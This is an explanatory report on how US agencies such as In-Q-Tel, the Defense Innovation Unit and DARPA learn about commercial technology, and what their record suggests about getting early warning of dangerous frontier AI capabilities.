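# How Defense Agencies Track Commercial Technology, and What Their Record Predicts for Frontier AI

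## Why do defense agencies need to watch private companies?

US defense and intelligence agencies track what private companies are inventing because companies now pay for most new technology. The shift to private funding has gone further in artificial intelligence (AI) than in any earlier field. The agencies track companies through several bodies, some of them decades old. The best known are In-Q-Tel, a venture investor that the CIA founded; the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from technology firms; and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

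The Department of Defense, which runs DIU and DARPA, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, when an executive order made that a secondary title (Federal Register, 2025). Statutes keep the old name until Congress changes them. In July 2026, the House passed a defense bill that would do so (Associated Press, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026).

### Who pays for research

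In 1964 the federal government paid for 67% of all research and development (R&D) in the United States, and business paid for 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). That was the highest federal share since the official series began in 1953. Much of the money was military. *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a Congressional Research Service study by Gallo, puts US defense R&D at 36% of the world's R&D in 1960.

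Business overtook the federal government in R&D funding in 1980, and its lead has grown since. The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), which has the newest official totals, puts US R&D at about $993 billion in 2024. Business paid $743 billion of that and the federal government $186 billion, or about 19%. The 2024 numbers are estimates that the statisticians expect to revise, but no plausible revision would close the gap.

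Over those sixty years, federal R&D spending nearly doubled after inflation, from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024 (both in 2017 dollars), according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Business spending grew much faster. The share of federal R&D funding that went to work done inside companies also fell, from more than half in 1964 to about a fifth in 2024, while far more went to universities and the government's own laboratories. The last row of the table below, which combines the National Science Board's and NCSES's figures, is therefore the important one for an agency that wants to know what companies are doing.

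| | 1964 | 1980 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share of all US R&D funding | 67% | 47% | 19% |
| Business share of all US R&D funding | 31% | 49% | 75% |
| Share of the R&D done inside companies that federal money paid for | 56% | 30% | 5% |

The 5% figure may be a little low, because agencies record more R&D money going to companies than companies report receiving. By their own count, five of the main federal funders committed about $69 billion to business R&D in 2024, which would be 9% of the R&D companies performed.

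An official who pays for a project helps set its goals, reads its progress reports and receives the result. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for roughly half the research done inside American companies, so officials had some view of that work without setting out to monitor it. Companies did most of the country's R&D then, as they do now, but the government is no longer their main customer for it and has lost the knowledge it gained by funding the work.

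In the 1990s, the CIA "felt itself being left behind" in technology, according to Yannuzzi's *In-Q-Tel*, the agency's own account of why it founded the fund. The CIA had once inspired the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the Corona reconnaissance satellites. After the World Wide Web arrived, capital and talent flowed to companies that had no need of the CIA, and many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what it wanted. Mara's *Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs*, a National Defense University paper of January 2011, similarly says that the government as a whole "no longer had its finger on the pulse of technology development". An essay in the defense publication War on the Rocks says the Pentagon must now "court and adapt innovation, rather than drive it".

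### Frontier AI as the extreme case

The government has never been the main builder or buyer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), President Biden's national security adviser said that government had taken an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the Internet, but not in most of the recent AI revolution, though he credited the Defense Department and other agencies with a large share of AI funding in the twentieth century. Three days before leaving office, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan added that AI development sits outside the system of security clearances. A software company may lack the cleared staff and established channels that a traditional weapons contractor uses to share secrets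 with officials.

Ownership of AI supercomputers has also shifted from governments to companies. In 2019 government machines such as Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dominated the list of the largest AI supercomputers. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the share of computing performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose to about 80%. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Summit had cost about $200 million in today's money, and Colossus an estimated $7 billion. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, but it probably covers government ones better than private ones, so the true gap is likely wider. Agencies can still rent private machines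 through cloud services, but renting doesn't show them what the owner is training on its other machines.

A single company now spends on the scale of a government department. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, it would spend about $22 billion a year. The Department of Energy, which owns Summit and El Capitan, committed $16 billion to all its R&D in 2025. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's computing also serves paying customers. Anthropic also disclosed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure, about three times all federal R&D spending in 2024, though some of those contracts run for as long as 20 years.

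As the companies have grown, they have published less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia produced one. The count is not exhaustive because it relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models. People who follow the field through its papers can therefore learn less about the systems that matter most.

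### Six ways to learn what a company is building

An agency that no longer pays for the work can take a stake in the company doing it. In-Q-Tel has done this for the intelligence agencies since 1999, taking part ownership in start-ups and paying them to adapt their products to intelligence needs. An agency can also buy commercial technology. Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened DIU in Silicon Valley in 2015 to get such technology to the armed forces on faster contracts than the standard procurement rules allow. A third option is to fund research, as DARPA has since 1958. Its program managers, who each serve for a few years, design research programs and pay companies and universities to carry them out.

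The other three ways need no investment, purchase or grant. Analysts can watch from outside, using publications, patents, expert panels and intelligence. Officials can test the product, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does with AI models by agreement with their developers. The maker can also tell the government about the product, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

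These channels differ in whether they need the company's consent. Outside watchers don't need it, so they see mostly what a company chooses to publish or what spies can get. An investor sees much more, but only at companies that want its money. A start-up in 1999 was likely to want it, but a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars is less likely to.

### What counts as early warning

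For AI, the worry is a dangerous capability: an ability of a model that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale, helping to make a biological weapon, or acting outside human control. Early warning means news of such a capability that someone sees, understands and passes to a person able to act while there is still time. A channel gives early warning only if all four of these things happen:

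1. Someone sees the capability.
2. Someone understands what it means.
3. Someone tells a person with the power to act.
4. The news arrives with time left.

Lead time runs from when someone able to act receives the warning to when the harm becomes possible. How much is needed depends on the remedy. Three weeks may be enough to patch software but is useless for redesigning a submarine. AI shortens lead time in particular. Sullivan warned officers at the National War College that an AI application they were working on could look fundamentally different six weeks later.

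An invented example shows how a government can spot an important technology and still fail to act on it. A twelve-person start-up builds a cheap magnetic sensor that can find a submerged submarine from a small drone. Its founders pitch to a government venture fund, where the investment officer, a former engineer, sees at once that the Navy has nothing comparable. But the agency behind the fund has asked for data-analysis tools this year, so the officer politely declines and files the notes. Nobody who runs submarines hears of the company, and two years later a foreign navy is flying drones that carry its sensor.

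The channel worked for the first two steps, because the officer saw the sensor and understood it. It failed at the third because no one told a person who could act, even though everyone in the story did their job. A phone call to the Navy would have fixed that, but the warning might still have come too late if quieter submarines take ten years to build.

Mara found a similar problem in real programs. OnPoint Technologies, a venture fund that the Army set up in 2002 to find better sources of power and energy, had reviewed more than 500 business plans. Several of the armed services were interested in power and energy, yet Mara met numerous officials who had never heard of the fund. Little of what its staff learned reached anyone else. Secrecy was a minor obstacle, since most of the companies and investors Mara interviewed were glad for other agencies to see their work. The proposed remedy was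 a searchable database with a page on each company, which would probably require no more than one extra employee per program. This evidence comes from conversations rather than a count. The services missed a chance to buy, not a threat, but a warning about a threat would have had to reach them the same way.

### Adopting a technology and being warned about it

Mara credits government venture funds with four benefits: a wider "window" on new technology, more potential suppliers, more use of private investment, and faster acquisition. Only the first concerns knowledge, specifically what an agency learns about private innovation from its dealings with companies. Mara's reason for wanting even this knowledge is that it lets the government use private developments and avoid paying twice for the same work.

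Adoption starts from a need, because the CIA gives In-Q-Tel a list of problems and In-Q-Tel looks for companies that can solve them. The most valuable warnings are about things nobody put on the list, like the submarine sensor. Warnings also need to reach different people. Yannuzzi wrote that the most important measure of In-Q-Tel's success would be whether CIA components accepted its solutions, and that the venture would be "judged a failure" if line managers did not use them. A line manager who needs better search software is the right person to judge a search product, but usually the wrong person to tell that a new product endangers the country. Delay also matters more for warnings, since a warning that comes a year after the harm is useless, while an agency that adopts a good tool a year after everyone else has lost a year's use of it.

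The two aims can even conflict. In-Q-Tel's founders knew that entrepreneurs might suspect the CIA of other motives, so Yannuzzi stated that the fund was not a front company and would not start work that the government would later classify. Entrepreneurs who expected an investor to report their most alarming results to the authorities might share less with that investor.

People who shop for technology inevitably learn about it. One of In-Q-Tel's first projects was a "roadmap" of everyone working in its area of information technology, partly to judge the direction and pace of research. The roadmap put In-Q-Tel in a good position to notice a surprise, but In-Q-Tel used it to choose partners and decide where to spend its own research money.

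DARPA is a partial exception among the three bodies, because its founders wanted to prevent another technological surprise like the Soviet Sputnik satellite. It has mostly tried to do this by developing the technology first. Warning is the main job only of the offices that watch technology from outside, and their analysts have no stake, purchase or grant to give them access to a company.

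## What does In-Q-Tel let intelligence agencies see?

Unlike outside analysts, In-Q-Tel's staff can read start-ups' business plans, question their engineers and sit in on the board meetings of the companies they back. It is less clear how much of what they learn reaches the agencies that fund In-Q-Tel.

### Why the CIA wanted a company outside the government

By early 1998 the CIA's leaders had decided that they could not match the technology industry's speed or compete with it for talent. Yannuzzi, who served on the start-up team, credits the idea of an outside company to Ruth David, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology. A few CIA employees spent four months testing the idea with venture capitalists, executives and members of Congress, many of whom criticized parts of it. The CIA then asked Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, to found a nonprofit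 corporation. In-Q-Tel was legally formed in February 1999, received its first CIA contract a month later and had a first-year budget of about $28 million.

Molzahn (2003), in *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model*, adds that the team had also considered purely governmental designs but rejected them, mainly because it doubted that a government office could react quickly enough to the market.

Procurement law was another obstacle. The Pentagon had found that small companies often refuse government work because following the standard contracting rules costs them too much. So the CIA copied the other transaction agreement, a kind of contract that DARPA was already using and that falls outside those rules. The resulting five-year charter let In-Q-Tel make deals without asking the CIA first. Yannuzzi argued that a large parent organization naturally tries to control a small offshoot, and so destroys the speed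 it wanted the offshoot to have. The CIA would therefore judge In-Q-Tel by the solutions it produced and not interfere in individual decisions.

The CIA also limited In-Q-Tel to unclassified work, at least at first. A start-up wants to sell its invention to everyone, and it can't do that if the government later classifies it. Even one such case would have destroyed In-Q-Tel's credibility with companies. The restriction hampered the CIA less than it would have in the 1960s, because ordinary businesses now wanted many of the same things as spies, such as data mining, machine translation, image analysis and secure networks. In-Q-Tel was meant to invest in technology that both needed.

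But secrecy still limits what agencies can learn from In-Q-Tel's companies. Few people at start-ups have security clearances, so the companies often can't talk directly to the officials who will use their products. The companies complained about this repeatedly to Mara. A company that doesn't know what an agency is worried about can't tell which news to pass on.

### How a deal works

The CIA and In-Q-Tel worked out a formal process in the first few years, and its main steps are these:

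1. Each year the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a CIA office that had 13 staff in 2003, asks people across the agency what they need. It ranks the answers, takes out anything classified and gives In-Q-Tel the resulting "problem set". The one for 2001 included secure mobile offices, ways of searching the Web and internet privacy.
2. In-Q-Tel looks for companies that could solve the problems. Some send in business plans, and other investors recommend some. In-Q-Tel also hunts for them. Steve Bowsher, now its chief executive, joined in 2006 and trained associates to comb newsletters and blogs for promising firms and cold-call them, as German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, describes.
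3. In-Q-Tel's own specialists examine the technology. One chief executive remembered "a bunch of PhDs" who spent two or three months at the company and raised points that no business customer ever had.
4. In-Q-Tel checks with the interface center that the company fits a problem, then invests. It can take an equity stake (part ownership), pay for a work program that adapts the product to an agency's need, or do both. Mara's example of a work program is a company with a new antenna that the CIA needs at half the size.
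5. An In-Q-Tel observer joins the company's board. The observer has no vote but can see all the company's information.
6. The agency tries the product in a pilot, which in 2003 normally lasted 12 to 18 months. If it works, the agency buys it from the company under a separate contract.

The interface center's check is somewhat at odds with the promise that deals need no approval. Molzahn describes "a significant amount of coordination" between the CIA and the formally independent company. Reinert (2013), in *In-Q-Tel: The Central Intelligence Agency as Venture Capitalist*, notes that the center also has an observer on In-Q-Tel's board.

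The board seat is cheap. According to Reinert, In-Q-Tel usually put $500,000 to $3 million into a company, and only 15 to 20% of that bought equity. In-Q-Tel therefore paid between $75,000 and $600,000 for a continuous view of everything the directors see. An In-Q-Tel director explained the appeal in 2004, saying that a mere customer is often the last to know when something goes wrong at a company.

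An investor also sees failures. Altaeros, which In-Q-Tel invested in, built an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. People from In-Q-Tel and a government agency watched it tear apart during a demonstration at an old mining site. The agency suggested a supplier of stronger fabric, and the next version worked. Someone who read only Altaeros's press releases would probably have heard only about the version that worked.

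In 2001, a panel from Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit, reviewed In-Q-Tel for Congress. It found few problems with how In-Q-Tel picked companies but many with getting their products into the CIA. New software had to pass up to six review boards, and important users inside the CIA didn't know what In-Q-Tel could do for them. The CIA responded by paying for pilots out of a separate fund, so that an office could test a product without spending its own budget.

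In-Q-Tel now reports much better results. Jenny Irvine, its vice president of technology, gave a pilot rate of about 70% and an adoption rate of about 50% in Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps* (2026). Those rates are high for such young companies, but they depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Mara noticed that the 100 or more "technology transition events" In-Q-Tel had reported by 2011 included prototypes and trials that might never lead to a purchase.

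### What the problem set leaves out

Searching from a list of known needs can miss important fields, such as biology. In *Frontline Innovations*, a public Council on Foreign Relations discussion from about 2024, Bowsher recalled noticing several years earlier that biology was missing from the annual lists. When In-Q-Tel asked its partner agencies why, they agreed that biology was important but said it wasn't their job.

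In-Q-Tel set up a biology practice anyway, which became one of its five main areas of investment. That is to its credit, and it shows that the staff can look beyond the list when they want to. But suppose that in those years they had come across a start-up whose product made it easy to build a pathogen. They would have understood the danger, but the agencies they would naturally have called had just told them that biology was someone else's responsibility.

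### What Mara's survey found

Mara's 2011 study is still one of the most detailed public accounts of what the government gets for its money. Mara interviewed private and corporate venture capitalists and funded companies on condition of anonymity. In June 2009, Mara sent a survey to about 100 companies that In-Q-Tel or the Army's OnPoint fund had backed. Thirty-nine In-Q-Tel companies and six OnPoint companies replied, fewer than half of those surveyed. Companies that had good experiences with the programs may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are rough.

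The study's central idea is deal flow, the stream of business plans that companies show to an investor. In-Q-Tel had reviewed more than 7,500 plans and made just over 100 investments, or about one for every 75 plans. Private venture firms also fund around 1% of what they see. In-Q-Tel saw the plans of the 7,400 or so companies it turned down only once, at an early stage, but it could keep watching the hundred or so it backed and so learned much more about them.

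Of the 103 companies in the portfolio, 62 (60%) had never had a federal contract or a small-business research grant before In-Q-Tel invested. This is the firmest number in the study because it comes from public contract records, and it supports Mara's view that In-Q-Tel was finding companies the agencies would otherwise have missed. The investment also made companies more likely to sell to the government. About 26% of those that answered the survey said they had been highly or extremely likely to do so before they met In-Q-Tel, and 79% said they were afterward.

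The money itself mattered less. 59% said they would very likely have raised enough without In-Q-Tel, and more than half ranked its equity stake as the least valuable benefit, below the work program, the introductions to customers and the In-Q-Tel name. About 65% called the work program highly or extremely important for developing their technology, while roughly a third said the same of the equity. Mara concluded that In-Q-Tel should do more work programs and buy less equity.

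That's sensible advice if the aim is to create new technology. But for an agency that wants to see new technology, it doesn't matter much that someone else would have paid, and the equity may be worth having for the board seat alone, as Mara concedes. The survey also shows why companies let In-Q-Tel invest. Most could get cash elsewhere, but they couldn't easily get the CIA as a customer.

In-Q-Tel was weakest at sharing what it learned. Mara found that most of this knowledge stayed inside In-Q-Tel, as it did at OnPoint. Some intelligence offices that helped pay for In-Q-Tel could suggest investments but had no systematic way to search the companies it had examined. An office that wanted to know how quickly some branch of software was advancing could not look it up, although In-Q-Tel had probably read dozens of business plans on the subject.

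This may have improved. Bowsher told German that In-Q-Tel now writes up its research on start-ups, including those it decides not to fund, for the intelligence agencies. Bowsher also recalled a CIA director of science and technology who valued In-Q-Tel because it meant "no surprises". Whenever someone told the director about a technology that could affect the CIA, the director could reply that In-Q-Tel had given a briefing on it six months earlier.

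That is the most direct testimony that In-Q-Tel gives early warning, and six months is a useful amount of time. But it is praise from an unnamed customer, repeated by In-Q-Tel's own chief executive. An official who already knows about a technology also may not have acted on it.

### The Army's fund and the Pentagon's matchmaker

Mara compared In-Q-Tel with two military programs that tried to get the same view more cheaply. The Army's OnPoint fund started with about $62 million of unspent research money. The Defense Venture Catalyst Initiative, or DeVenCI, became an official Pentagon program in 2006 and made no investments. Volunteers from private venture firms suggested companies that might meet a military need, and DeVenCI introduced the companies to the people who had that need.

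| | In-Q-Tel | OnPoint | DeVenCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offered companies | Equity stakes and work programs | Equity stakes | Meetings, and later some money for field tests |
| Companies it looked at | More than 7,500 business plans | More than 500 business plans | 128 companies presented at its events |
| Companies it invested in | About 100 | 13 | None |
| Continuing view of a company | Board observer | Board seat | None |
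| Share of its companies with no earlier government contracts | At least 60% | 100% | At least 47% |

OnPoint was good at getting power and energy products into Army use, but it gave the Army little view of companies in other fields. Its staff earned bonuses when the Army adopted a product, and one of its 13 companies made a charge indicator for a standard battery that reportedly saved the Army more than $281 million. The fund's value had grown to almost $150 million by 2009, but its authority to receive new money had expired.

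DeVenCI learned something about several private firms' deal flow through its volunteers, for a fraction of what investing would have cost. The military people who needed the technology also attended its meetings, so the knowledge didn't stay with an investment officer. But they saw each company at only one meeting, and only companies that someone had picked to match a known need. DeVenCI also had no equivalent of the CIA's interface center to turn a classified need into a question it could ask in public.

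### Keyhole and Palantir

In-Q-Tel's best-known early success is Keyhole, which made software for exploring a three-dimensional picture of the Earth. In-Q-Tel invested in 2003, working with what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied the Pentagon's maps and imagery. According to a history published by In-Q-Tel, now called IQT, the agency was using the software to support troops in Iraq within two weeks of adopting it. Google then bought Keyhole and turned its product into Google Earth.

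For a year or two, US intelligence officials knew before most of the world that ordinary people would soon be able to see detailed pictures of almost anywhere on their computers. Such pictures would help American soldiers, but they might also expose military bases that any country wanted to hide. Both German and IQT present the story as a successful adoption of new technology. Neither mentions anyone at the CIA or the Pentagon using the head start to prepare for foreign armies having the same pictures, though someone may have done so in secret.

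In-Q-Tel had known Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, since the company's early days. Bowsher says that In-Q-Tel specializes in finding start-ups their first government customer, and that it did this for Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. In July 2025 the stock market valued Palantir at about $250 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, on less than $3 billion of annual revenue.

In-Q-Tel's stake in Palantir probably gave intelligence agencies little early warning, though, because the company was building software for them and they were always going to be among the first to know what it could do. The stake gave them a useful supplier and some influence over an unfinished product. An early stake gives more warning when the company is building for everyone, as Keyhole was, because the agency and its adversaries are then likely to get the technology at about the same time.

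### In-Q-Tel today

In-Q-Tel has about $1 billion in assets and gets around $100 million a year from the government. It won't disclose its total investment, but German used 25 years of its tax filings to estimate that it has invested at least $1.8 billion. It has backed more than 800 companies, and Bowsher told the Council on Foreign Relations that half of its investment money goes into hardware. It has offices in London, Sydney, Singapore and Munich and works with more than 15 US agencies. Its timeline, which runs to 2024, lists partners including the FBI, the NSA and the Space Force, but not the Commerce Department, whose CAISI tests AI models.

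In-Q-Tel reviews nearly 1,000 companies a year and invests in about 80. Twenty years ago it received about 600 plans a year and funded about ten companies. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, since reading a submitted plan takes less work than researching a company. If they are roughly comparable, In-Q-Tel now makes eight times as many investments but looks at fewer than twice as many companies.

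In-Q-Tel still gives intelligence agencies a very good view of defense technology. German cites a 2025 index of the 100 fastest-growing venture-backed defense start-ups and notes that In-Q-Tel had invested in 32 of them, far more than any other fund. Companies still want what it offers. The head of a German drone maker credited US investors including In-Q-Tel with helping it win work from the CIA and the FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*.

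In-Q-Tel's strategy is changing, however. Bowsher told Axios in May that it would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomous machines, military logistics and critical infrastructure (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026). The change is meant to get technology into use faster. About a dozen of In-Q-Tel's roughly 180 people left or lost their jobs. It may still review as many companies as before, but with fewer investments it will probably have access to fewer companies' boardrooms.

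### Who should own the window?

In March 2026, Politico reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, wanted to replace the CIA as In-Q-Tel's main overseer. Her office was finalizing a plan to become its "primary federal steward", according to six people who knew about it (Politico story excerpted in Climateer Invest's *ICYMI*, 2026). Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reports warnings from the CIA and others that the change could disrupt In-Q-Tel's independence.

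The idea had some merit. The director's office oversees all the intelligence agencies, so it is better placed than the CIA to circulate what In-Q-Tel learns, and Mara had found that circulation was the weak point. The objection was also serious. Companies talk to In-Q-Tel partly because it behaves like an investor, and a fight between two agencies over who controls it could discourage them.

The plan seems to have ended with Gabbard's tenure. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported that she resigned in May after a months-long feud between her office and the CIA over other matters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave June 19 as her last day. President Trump put Bill Pulte in charge of the office until the Senate confirms a successor. There has been no public sign of a transfer since, and in September the CIA's *tech collaboration* page still listed In-Q-Tel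 as an affiliated partner.

In October, the CIA again joined In-Q-Tel in an agreement with the Pentagon. Military organizations had made such arrangements before, and the U.S. Army's *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* describes one. The new agreement is broader. It gives the Pentagon's research and engineering office access to In-Q-Tel's scouting and its portfolio of early-stage companies, according to the department's announcement as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). In-Q-Tel will look for companies and vet their technology in six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons, and hypersonics. The department had put a senior official in charge of each area in January (War Department,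 2026), so In-Q-Tel now has obvious people to send its findings to.

This fixes part of the problem that Mara described. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, called the arrangement "technology scouting", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But the Pentagon wants to scout for things to buy. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary responsible, set a single benchmark for the first 12 months, which is to get commercial prototypes into field trials with combat commands. In Dodd's view, "technological superiority will not be determined by who invents a capability first". That is a reasonable view for a buyer, but someone whose job was to give warning would care a great deal about who invents a capability first.

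### The case against In-Q-Tel

Reinert makes the fullest legal argument against the arrangement. Since 1949 the CIA has been able to spend money without following the normal laws on government spending, and to account for it with a simple certificate. In-Q-Tel adds a private company to that exemption. The 2001 review panel asked for a full assessment when the first charter ran out in July 2004, but the CIA renewed the charter without one. In 2013 Reinert could find no later independent review.

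Reinert also worries that In-Q-Tel's investments could cause trouble abroad. In 2006 In-Q-Tel invested in a company whose software tracked medical records for Canadian hospitals, and Ontario's government investigated whether the CIA could read them. The CIA could not, but Reinert asks what would have happened if the customers had been in China.

Others have raised conflicts of interest. German notes press reports that a few of In-Q-Tel's trustees had ties to companies it backed, and that the nonprofit's chief executive earns about $2 million a year. According to Reinert, part of employees' pay went into a fund that invested one dollar for every three that In-Q-Tel invested. This is a sensible way to make employees choose investments carefully, but it also gives anyone who discovers something alarming at a portfolio company a financial reason to hope that nobody draws attention to it.

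The replies answer some criticisms better than others. Yannuzzi emphasized that In-Q-Tel is open about its link to the CIA and files public tax returns, and judged its security risks no worse than those of other technology companies. Reinert acknowledges that a committee of independent directors sets the pay. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got In-Q-Tel running, told German that the chief executive earns far less than the head of Northrop Grumman, and that critics don't write about what exists because of In-Q-Tel. Her comparison is a fair answer about the salary, but it doesn't address the trustees. The 2001 panel concluded that In-Q-Tel's potential advantages outweighed its risks, but In-Q-Tel was then only two years old.

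Reinert proposes that In-Q-Tel stop buying equity and rely on licenses and development contracts, which already make up most of its spending. This would reduce the legal exposure, and Mara's survey suggests that most companies wouldn't mind. But the agencies would probably lose their best view of the companies, since In-Q-Tel would become just another customer.

### Has In-Q-Tel backed a frontier AI developer?

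The public record doesn't show that In-Q-Tel has ever held a stake in a frontier AI developer. Bowsher's examples of commercial successes were Databricks, FireEye, Cloudera and GitLab. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, comes closest to being one. Axios also names the drone maker Neros, the satellite company ICEYE and a cyber firm called Twenty. Neither these accounts nor In-Q-Tel's own timeline lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI among its investments.

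In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret, so this isn't proof. But a hidden stake in a frontier developer would be unlike its usual investments. Bowsher describes the typical company as two people with a set of slides, six months to two years away from a product and needing a first government customer. Frontier developers have many customers, and In-Q-Tel's usual investment would be a tiny fraction of one of their funding rounds.

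In-Q-Tel is more likely to encounter frontier AI secondhand, through start-ups that build products on someone else's model. Applied AI is first on the Pentagon's list, so In-Q-Tel should soon meet more of these start-ups. They can show it how people are using models already on sale, but usually not unreleased models, which they haven't seen.

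## What does the Pentagon learn by buying from technology companies?

DIU hears from companies that want the Pentagon as a customer, while In-Q-Tel hears from start-ups that want an investor. Companies sent DIU 2,436 proposals in fiscal 2024 (the year to September 2024), more than twice the number of companies that In-Q-Tel reviews in a year. DIU can then pay for a trial and see whether the product works on a real military problem. But it learns mainly about the product on offer, which is a serious limit with frontier AI because companies have new capabilities for some time before anyone can buy them.

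### How DIU buys

DIU began in April 2015 as DIUx (x for "Experimental") and at first mostly built connections between the military and industry. A year later Carter gave it a new direction, and it began buying through a procedure called the commercial solutions opening. The steps and target times below come from *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

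1. Someone in the military brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff work out what the person really needs and check that a commercial market exists that could supply it. This step has no target time.
2. DIU publishes the problem on its website for about 10 days. A company answers with a short paper or slide deck, normally no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. DIU evaluates the answers and invites some of the companies to pitch. It asks the best of them for a full proposal and negotiates an agreement. All of this should take 60 to 90 days.
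4. The company carries out a prototype project under an other transaction agreement, the same kind of contract that the CIA copied for In-Q-Tel. This should take 12 to 24 months.
5. If the prototype succeeds, the military can give the company a production contract without holding another competition. This step has no target time either.

The shortcut in the last step is legal only if companies competed for the prototype, so the Defense Innovation Unit commits in its standing solicitation to use competition as far as practicable.

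DIU describes the problem broadly and lets companies propose solutions it may not have expected. For Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to build a sort of internet in space, DIU received 132 proposals and signed nine agreements. Officials told GAO that they could learn from what the companies offered because they had not fixed the requirements in advance. In another project, which uses commercial data to detect interference with GPS, the military partner said the industry was changing so fast that it would have struggled to choose a supplier without DIU's help.

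GAO found that DIU missed its own 90-day deadline on 85% of awards and took about 172 days on average. At the pace Sullivan described to the officers, an AI application could change fundamentally four times between a company's proposal and the start of the prototype.

### Proposals, prototypes and products

Between fiscal 2016 and 2023, DIU signed 450 prototype agreements worth about $1.7 billion. It reported that 51% of completed projects had "transitioned", meaning that the military gave at least one of the companies a production contract. Of the 450 agreements, 62 (14%) led to production. The lower figure slightly understates DIU's success, since it often pays several companies to work on the same problem and some prototypes were still under way.

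Doug Beck, then DIU's director, gave Congress the totals for fiscal 2024. Defense Daily took those for fiscal 2023 from DIU's annual report.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems published | 33 | 27 |
| Proposals received | 1,768 | 2,436 |
| Prototype agreements signed | 90 | 81 |
| Products that moved into military use | 10 | 13 |

DIU received many more proposals in 2024 but signed fewer agreements, so roughly one proposal in 30 led to a prototype, compared with one in 20 the year before. It is therefore getting to know a smaller share of the companies it hears from, and it knows most of the others only from a few pages and perhaps a pitch. The number of products reaching users is also small for an organization whose funding rose more than fivefold in 2024, to $983 million. But a prototype takes a year or two, so much of the new money had not had time to produce anything.

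In December 2023 Congress made the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) report directly to the defense secretary instead of to the under secretary for research and engineering. Beck, the director, left in August 2025, and the under secretary, Emil Michael, became acting director. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Michael the department's single chief technology officer, with oversight of DIU and DARPA. Since then, DIU has shown industry slides that feature the critical technology areas set by Emil Michael's office. The slides also mention that Michael Dodd, the official behind the new In-Q-Tel agreement, used to work at DIU.

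This arrangement could help with warnings, because one official now oversees several of the Pentagon's main contacts with technology companies. It also means that much depends on how that official gets along with a given company.

### What GAO found

Congress asked GAO to assess how well DIU was getting commercial technology into wide use. The auditors analyzed DIU's data on every agreement since 2016, studied six of the larger projects and interviewed the people using the results. They also compared DIU's management with GAO's list of good practices.

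In August 2023 DIU announced a new strategy, DIU 3.0, to focus on the military's most critical needs and deliver products in quantity. It planned to set measurable goals by February 2024, but in September 2024 officials told GAO that they still had none and could not say when they would. GAO concluded that DIU had no clear way to know whether the strategy was working. The previous strategy had five performance goals, but only two, the time to make an award and the time to complete a prototype, had consistent targets. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. William Russell, the GAO director responsible, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had already shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly, and that goals would help its leaders correct course.

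None of DIU's five earlier goals measured what its staff learned about technology. The closest was a count of proposals and of agreements with first-time suppliers, which treated every proposal the same no matter how much staff learned from it. As a result, nobody can say how often someone at DIU saw something important in a proposal and told an official outside the project. GAO did not criticize this gap, because Congress had asked about adoption.

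DIU can pass on such news through staff it has placed in the combatant commands and through a group of Pentagon innovation offices it formed in December 2023. GAO found that the group followed six of eight recommended practices for working together but had no method for assessing its results.

### Who never pitches

The Pentagon learns more about a product by using it than by reading a brochure. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater vehicle for the Navy in 2019, and the Navy could judge from its own trials how well each prototype found objects on the sea floor. But a trial doesn't show what a supplier plans to build next, what its failed experiments revealed or what its engineers worry about. DIU asks a company to propose a solution to a stated problem in five pages, and the company has no reason to volunteer the rest.

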